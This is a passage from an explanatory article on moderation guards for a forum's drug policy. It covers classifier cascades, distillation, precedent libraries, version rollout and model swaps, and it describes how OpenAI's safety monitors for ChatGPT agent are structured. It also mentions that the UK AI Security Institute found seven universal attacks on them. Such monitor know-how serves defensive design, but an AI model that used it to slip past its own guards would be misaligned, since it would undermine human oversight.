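The forum can use different guards for different posts, and it can change guards while a rule stays in force. It can screen posts with a guard that costs little to run and send only some of them to a more expensive model. It can enforce the ban on dosage advice with a prompted model at first and train a classifier later. It can also judge new posts by comparing them with old ones.

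### A cheap screen in front of a policy-reading model

In a cascade, a guard that uses little compute checks everything and passes some of it to a guard that uses more. OpenAI uses a cascade to keep ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and use other tools, from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to the product's system card, a fast classifier first checks whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns it to a category in a written taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see it. The cascade covers the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same arrangement for cybersecurity in GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a second stage similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

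The small classifier identifies only the topic, and the larger model applies the policy. OpenAI can therefore change which biology content is permitted by editing the policy text, without retraining the small classifier.

If the first stage costs c₁ per post and passes a share f of posts to a second stage costing c₂, the average cost is

c = c₁ + f × c₂.

About 50,000 of the forum's million daily posts mention drugs. A topic classifier with the recall and precision OpenAI reports for biology (96.0 and 73.7 percent) would flag about 65,000 posts. Having Claude Opus 4.6 judge only those would cost about $555 a day instead of $8,500. By the earlier formula, the model's break-even interval against a retrained classifier would rise from 2.4 days to 36.

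The saving has a price in recall. If the first stage passes on a share r₁ of violations, and the second catches a share r₂ of those it receives, the cascade's recall is

r = r₁ × r₂,

which can't exceed r₁ however good the second model is. The table shows what this means for the 5,000 posts a day that give dosage advice, with a second model that catches 90 percent of the ones it receives.

| First stage | Dosage posts passed on | Dosage posts caught |
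|---|---|---|
| The forum's old guard, trained on version 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug-topic classifier, 96% recall on dosage posts | 4,800 | 4,320 |
| Drug-topic classifier, 80% recall on dosage posts | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| None | 5,000 | 4,500 |

The setup in the first row is a mistake because the second model would never receive the posts that the new rule covers. It is tempting because the forum already owns that guard, which is cheap to run.

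The third row is easy to overlook because overall recall can hide it. A topic classifier that misses 1,000 of the 5,000 dosage posts and 1,000 of the other 45,000 drug posts still has an overall recall of 96 percent. Such a classifier could well be weakest on dosage advice, since a post like "Take half of what your friends take" names no drug. The forum can find out only by labeling a sample of the posts that the first stage discards.

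OpenAI's figures don't give the recall of its whole cascade. The 96.0 percent is for recognizing biology, measured on a sample that resembles ordinary traffic. The reasoning model's recall of 83.8 percent was measured on cases chosen for difficulty, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version.

A drug classifier can't screen posts for a rule on a new topic, such as gambling, so the forum would have to send every post to the second model until it had another screen. It could avoid this by using a small policy-following guard as the first stage. The guard's policy would be deliberately broad, such as "any mention of drugs, or of how much of something to take", and the forum could edit it to cover new topics. ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools, likewise recommends fast classifiers for the first pass and slower models for hard cases. It presents CoPE-B-A4B as suited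 to a different stage from reasoning models.

### Enforcing with a prompt, then distilling

The forum can also use the two models in sequence. On the day the ban takes effect, a prompted model starts judging every post, and the forum stores each post with the model's verdict and the policy version. Once it has enough examples, the forum trains a small classifier on them, tests the classifier on posts that people have labeled, and then uses it in place of the prompted model. The forum switches back to the prompted model when the policy is next amended.

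In 2023, OpenAI suggested distilling GPT-4's moderation labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels, and their results show that the training step can work. Some policy-following guards are trained in a similar way. Zentropi, for example, trained CoPE-B-A4B on labels that a language model helped to revise in four passes.

A large forum collects the data quickly. With 90 percent recall, the prompted model flags 4,500 dosage posts on the first day. On a forum with 10,000 posts a day, it would flag 45 a day, and collecting 3,000 would take more than two months.

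Enforcement already produces the labels, so the switch costs only computing, an engineer's time and a test set. If that comes to $1,000, the savings cover it within hours when the switch replaces Claude Opus 4.6 on all posts, but take weeks to do so when it replaces gpt-oss-120b or CoPE-B-S1. Distillation therefore makes most sense when only an expensive model applies the new rule well and the rule then stays the same. A forum that is still arguing about exceptions should wait before distilling.

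Like any distilled classifier, the new guard inherits its teacher's errors in applying the policy. If the policy exempts warnings that a certain amount can kill but the teacher, here the prompted model, flags them anyway, the classifier will flag them too. Comparing the two models won't reveal the problem, because they agree. If the teacher is wrong on 0.4 percent of posts and the classifier disagrees with it on 0.3 percent, then by the earlier bound, the classifier's error rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 percent.

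Appeals correct only some of these mistakes. Users appeal when the forum removes a harmless post, and a moderator can then fix the label. Nobody appeals when the model misses dosage advice, so those posts stay in the log as "harmless". A forum that corrects its training data only through appeals will gradually train a more lenient guard.

A misreading is cheapest to fix before distillation, because afterward the correction requires another training run. The forum can have people check a few hundred of the model's verdicts on exempted and borderline posts, edit the prompt, and run the stored posts through it again. Relabeling a full day's traffic with gpt-oss-120b costs $51.

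### Editing precedents

Guards can also take the forum's policy from its past decisions. The policy then changes when moderators relabel the old cases.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built an early version at Meta, described in *Class-RAG*. Their system keeps a library of safe and unsafe examples. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two most similar examples of each kind and gives them to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which returns a probability that the prompt is unsafe. Edits to the library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

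Adding 1,691 examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision at every level of recall, where 1 is perfect) from 0.229 to 0.791 on a dataset unlike the training data. Some of these examples came from a held-back part of the same dataset and therefore closely resembled the test data.

Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library, so that safe examples counted as unsafe and unsafe ones as safe. The model's verdict changed for 99.49 percent of the safe prompts but for only 12.29 percent of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. The test is extreme, since no real amendment reverses everything. But if the guard treated cannabis posts like the unsafe prompts, relabeling the precedents after the forum allowed such posts would release only about 550 of the 4,500 it flags each day. These results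 suggest that editing the library works much better for forbidding content than for permitting it, at least when a safety-trained model makes the final decision.

CaseLaw, which Lu and colleagues tested on posts from Xiaohongshu, leaves the final decision to a vote among up to 16 similar cases. A model trained on 100,000 annotated posts first reduces each post to a structured summary, with six to eight suspicious passages in the original wording, the main claim, the topic and the style of expression. A second model turns the summary into a vector for comparison with the library. Case i may vote only if

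sᵢ ≥ τᵢ,

where sᵢ is its similarity to the new post and τᵢ is a threshold set for that case. Cases with subtle violations get higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

When the policy changes, moderators search for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, then correct the labels on those cases without changing either model. In Lu and colleagues' test, the revision that flipped 20 percent of the labels consisted of four exemptions, including ones for legal information and for factual accounts of one person's behavior.

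| Method | Average recall, old policy | Average recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |

The exemptions all loosened the policy, which is the kind of change Class-RAG had failed to handle. CaseLaw probably succeeded because it decides by vote, and a vote has no built-in definition of harm that could outweigh the new labels.

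The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. Lu and colleagues don't mention retraining the fine-tuned model on the new labels. If they left it unchanged, it would have kept about four-fifths of its correct answers, for a score of 61 percent, and gained a few more by chance. Its actual score of 65.6 percent is close to that. Class-RAG's score fits the same pattern, even though its library can be edited. The table may therefore compare one system that received the new labels with two that didn't.

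Moderators don't have to relabel every case. Suppose all 16 cases that vote on a dosage post are dosage posts, and moderators have relabeled a random 80 percent of such cases. The new label then wins about 99 percent of the time. If they have relabeled only 60 percent, it wins 72 percent of the time and ties 14 percent of the time. However, the cases that moderators overlook are unlikely to be random. If their keyword search misses a slang term, the cases that use that term will all keep voting for the old label.

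A library also takes work to build and maintain. CaseLaw's macro-F1 was 64.0 percent with 1,000 cases and 83.8 percent with 40,000. The score fell to 69.3 percent when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to about the same level when three-quarters of the cases were near-duplicates. A random sample of the forum's posts would be far more lopsided than eight to one, so the forum would have to collect violations deliberately, which is hardest when the rule is new.

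### Bringing version 2 into force

Whichever arrangement the forum chooses, it needs a safe way to move from version 1 of the drug policy to version 2. The first step is to give the new version a number and save under that number everything that affects a verdict, including the policy text, the full prompt, the model version, the threshold, and any examples or precedents. The number belongs in the log but not in the prompt.

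Next, the forum runs the old and new guards on the same live posts for a day or more, while only the old guard's verdicts take effect. Most verdicts will agree. Suppose 7,000 don't:

| Old verdict | New verdict | Posts | What reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Flagged | 6,200 | 4,500 give dosage advice, 1,700 are harmless |
| Flagged | Allowed | 800 | 500 offer drugs for sale, 300 are harmless |

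Reviewers can check samples instead of reading all 7,000. A random sample of 200 from the first row would include about 145 dosage posts and is large enough to estimate that row's share of correct flags to within about 6 percentage points. The second row is worth sampling separately because the amendment can't explain any of its 800 changes. Version 2 forbids everything that version 1 did, so each change is either an old false alarm that the new guard has corrected or a new mistake.

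The totals would hide this. Recall rises from 72 to 88 percent and precision falls only from 90 to about 87, but the forum would now let through 500 offers of drugs a day that it used to catch. It should find out why before going further. Running the new guard twice on the same posts shows how many changes are random variation.

The comparison can't reveal violations that both guards allow. In this example, the new guard still misses 500 dosage posts a day, and none of them appears in the table. The forum needs the labeled test set to measure misses like these.

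The forum then uses the reviewed posts to reset the decision threshold. If most of the 1,700 harmless posts scored just above the threshold, raising it will help, but if they scored near 1, the policy text probably needs another exception or a clearer definition.

It is fairer to deploy the new version to all users at once and phase in the consequences. Releasing it to a small share of users first, as engineers often do with software, would put two people who post the same advice on the same day under different rules. For the first few days, moderators could review newly flagged posts before the forum removes anything. At half a minute each, reading 6,200 posts a day would take about 52 hours, so a forum with few moderators may have to limit this review to posts near the threshold.

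The forum also has to decide what to do with posts written while dosage advice was allowed. Checking a year's archive with gpt-oss-120b would cost about $18,600. A sensible compromise might be to remove old dosage advice without penalizing the people who posted it. The policy should state this, since otherwise whoever schedules the archive check will decide it.

After deployment, the forum keeps checking samples of posts for errors. If the new rule is stricter, the forum should focus on posts the guard allowed. OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT agent is a useful example of how to handle the errors. Reports of failures come from social media, a bug bounty and production traffic. A dedicated team checks whether each failure can be reproduced and whether the guards missed it. The team then patches the automated systems, updates the policy and the tests, and considers whether a model needs retraining.

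Finally, the forum should be able to restore the whole saved version at once, because restoring the old policy text isn't enough if the model or threshold has changed too. For a precedent library, this means keeping the earlier labels. CaseLaw's maintenance procedure versions both the label changes and the lists of affected cases. Once the forum has announced the ban, though, going back to version 1 means openly failing to enforce it, so it is often better to keep the new rule and send its flags to moderators while someone repairs the guard. The forum can also use the log to find and restore every post that the faulty version removed.

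### Replacing the model under an unchanged policy

A forum that keeps its policy in a prompt can't switch models just by giving the same text to a new one, even when both models are guards from the same company. Zentropi's instructions for moving from its first CoPE model, CoPE-A-9B, to CoPE-B-A4B show why.

The prompt format changes, so software that builds the old prompt by joining pieces of text will fail. CoPE-B-A4B is also more confident on average, so old thresholds don't carry over. Suppose the forum sends posts that score between 0.3 and 0.8 to moderators. A model that scores more posts near 0 and 1 will send moderators fewer posts, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes. Zentropi advises setting new thresholds using a labeled sample of the operator's own traffic.

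Operators may also have to rewrite their policies. According to Zentropi, the newer model can draw finer distinctions from the same text, which sometimes changes the best wording. Zentropi stands to gain from this advice because it recommends its own platform for the rewriting, but its test results support the warning. The average F1 over seven harm areas barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81, but scores rose in some areas and fell in others.

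| Harm area | F1, CoPE-A-9B | F1, CoPE-B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.81 |

On sexual content, the share of wrong flags rose from 2 to 31 percent. A platform that upgraded because of the average could have started removing many permitted posts without changing its rules. Zentropi's remedy is to fit the policy more closely to the operator's labeled examples.

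A policy carefully tuned to one model is thus partly tied to that model, much as a classifier's policy is tied to its weights. Zentropi plans a new release every year, so an operator who follows its releases would have to retune the policy each time. The forum should give a new model the same side-by-side run and review as a new policy. It should also avoid changing the model and the policy on the same day, because it then couldn't tell which change had flipped a verdict.

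### Who answers for an edited prompt

When the policy was stored in a classifier's weights, a change had to pass through annotators and engineers before it took effect. This was slow, but one of them might ask whether the ban on dosage advice covered a nurse's answer about paracetamol. With a prompt, one member of the policy staff can change how the system treats a million posts a day within hours.

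Palla and colleagues point out that responsibility is hard to assign when policy writers, prompt engineers and model providers all shape a verdict. A workable division would make the person who approves the policy text answerable for what the rule forbids, and the person who runs the comparison answerable for how the guard applies it. The forum is responsible in every case to users whose posts are removed, even if the provider caused the error by changing the model without notice, because the forum chose the provider and could have kept testing.

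Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a record of prompt changes, which they call a "prompt genealogy" and which would resemble programmers' version control. They note that documenting every small edit at length would be a burden, but saving each one automatically takes almost no effort. Approval takes the most work, and the forum could decide how closely to review an edit by how many verdicts it flips. A punctuation change that flips 3,000 verdicts a day needs the same scrutiny as a new rule, while a long rewrite that flips almost none can be approved quickly.

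An appeal requires a record of the individual decision as well.

| Stored with each verdict | What it allows a reviewer to check |
|---|---|
| The post and any context the guard received | Whether the guard saw what the user actually wrote |
| Policy version and full prompt | Which rule applied at the time |
| Model version, score and threshold | Whether the case was close |
| Output of each stage, or the precedents and their labels | Where a mistake arose |
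| Any human decision, with its reason | Whether a person confirmed the verdict |

Running the guard again can't replace this record, because a prompted model may give a different answer the second time. CaseLaw, however, found the same five closest precedents for each post in all five runs on 5,000 posts, so a forum that kept the old library could show a user the cases that decided the outcome. Those cases show which posts the forum treated alike, but they don't include a written reason.

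The reviewer also has to know which policy to apply. If the forum removes a cannabis post on Monday and starts allowing such posts on Tuesday, the removal was correct under the old policy, but the post is acceptable under the new one. The forum could restore the post and either cancel any penalty or let it stand. Either choice is defensible, as long as the forum makes it before the appeals arrive and applies it to everyone.

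Outside auditors may need more than the logs. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, its policy text and the written reasoning of its monitors. That access made weaknesses easier for the institute to find than they would be for an attacker. The institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.
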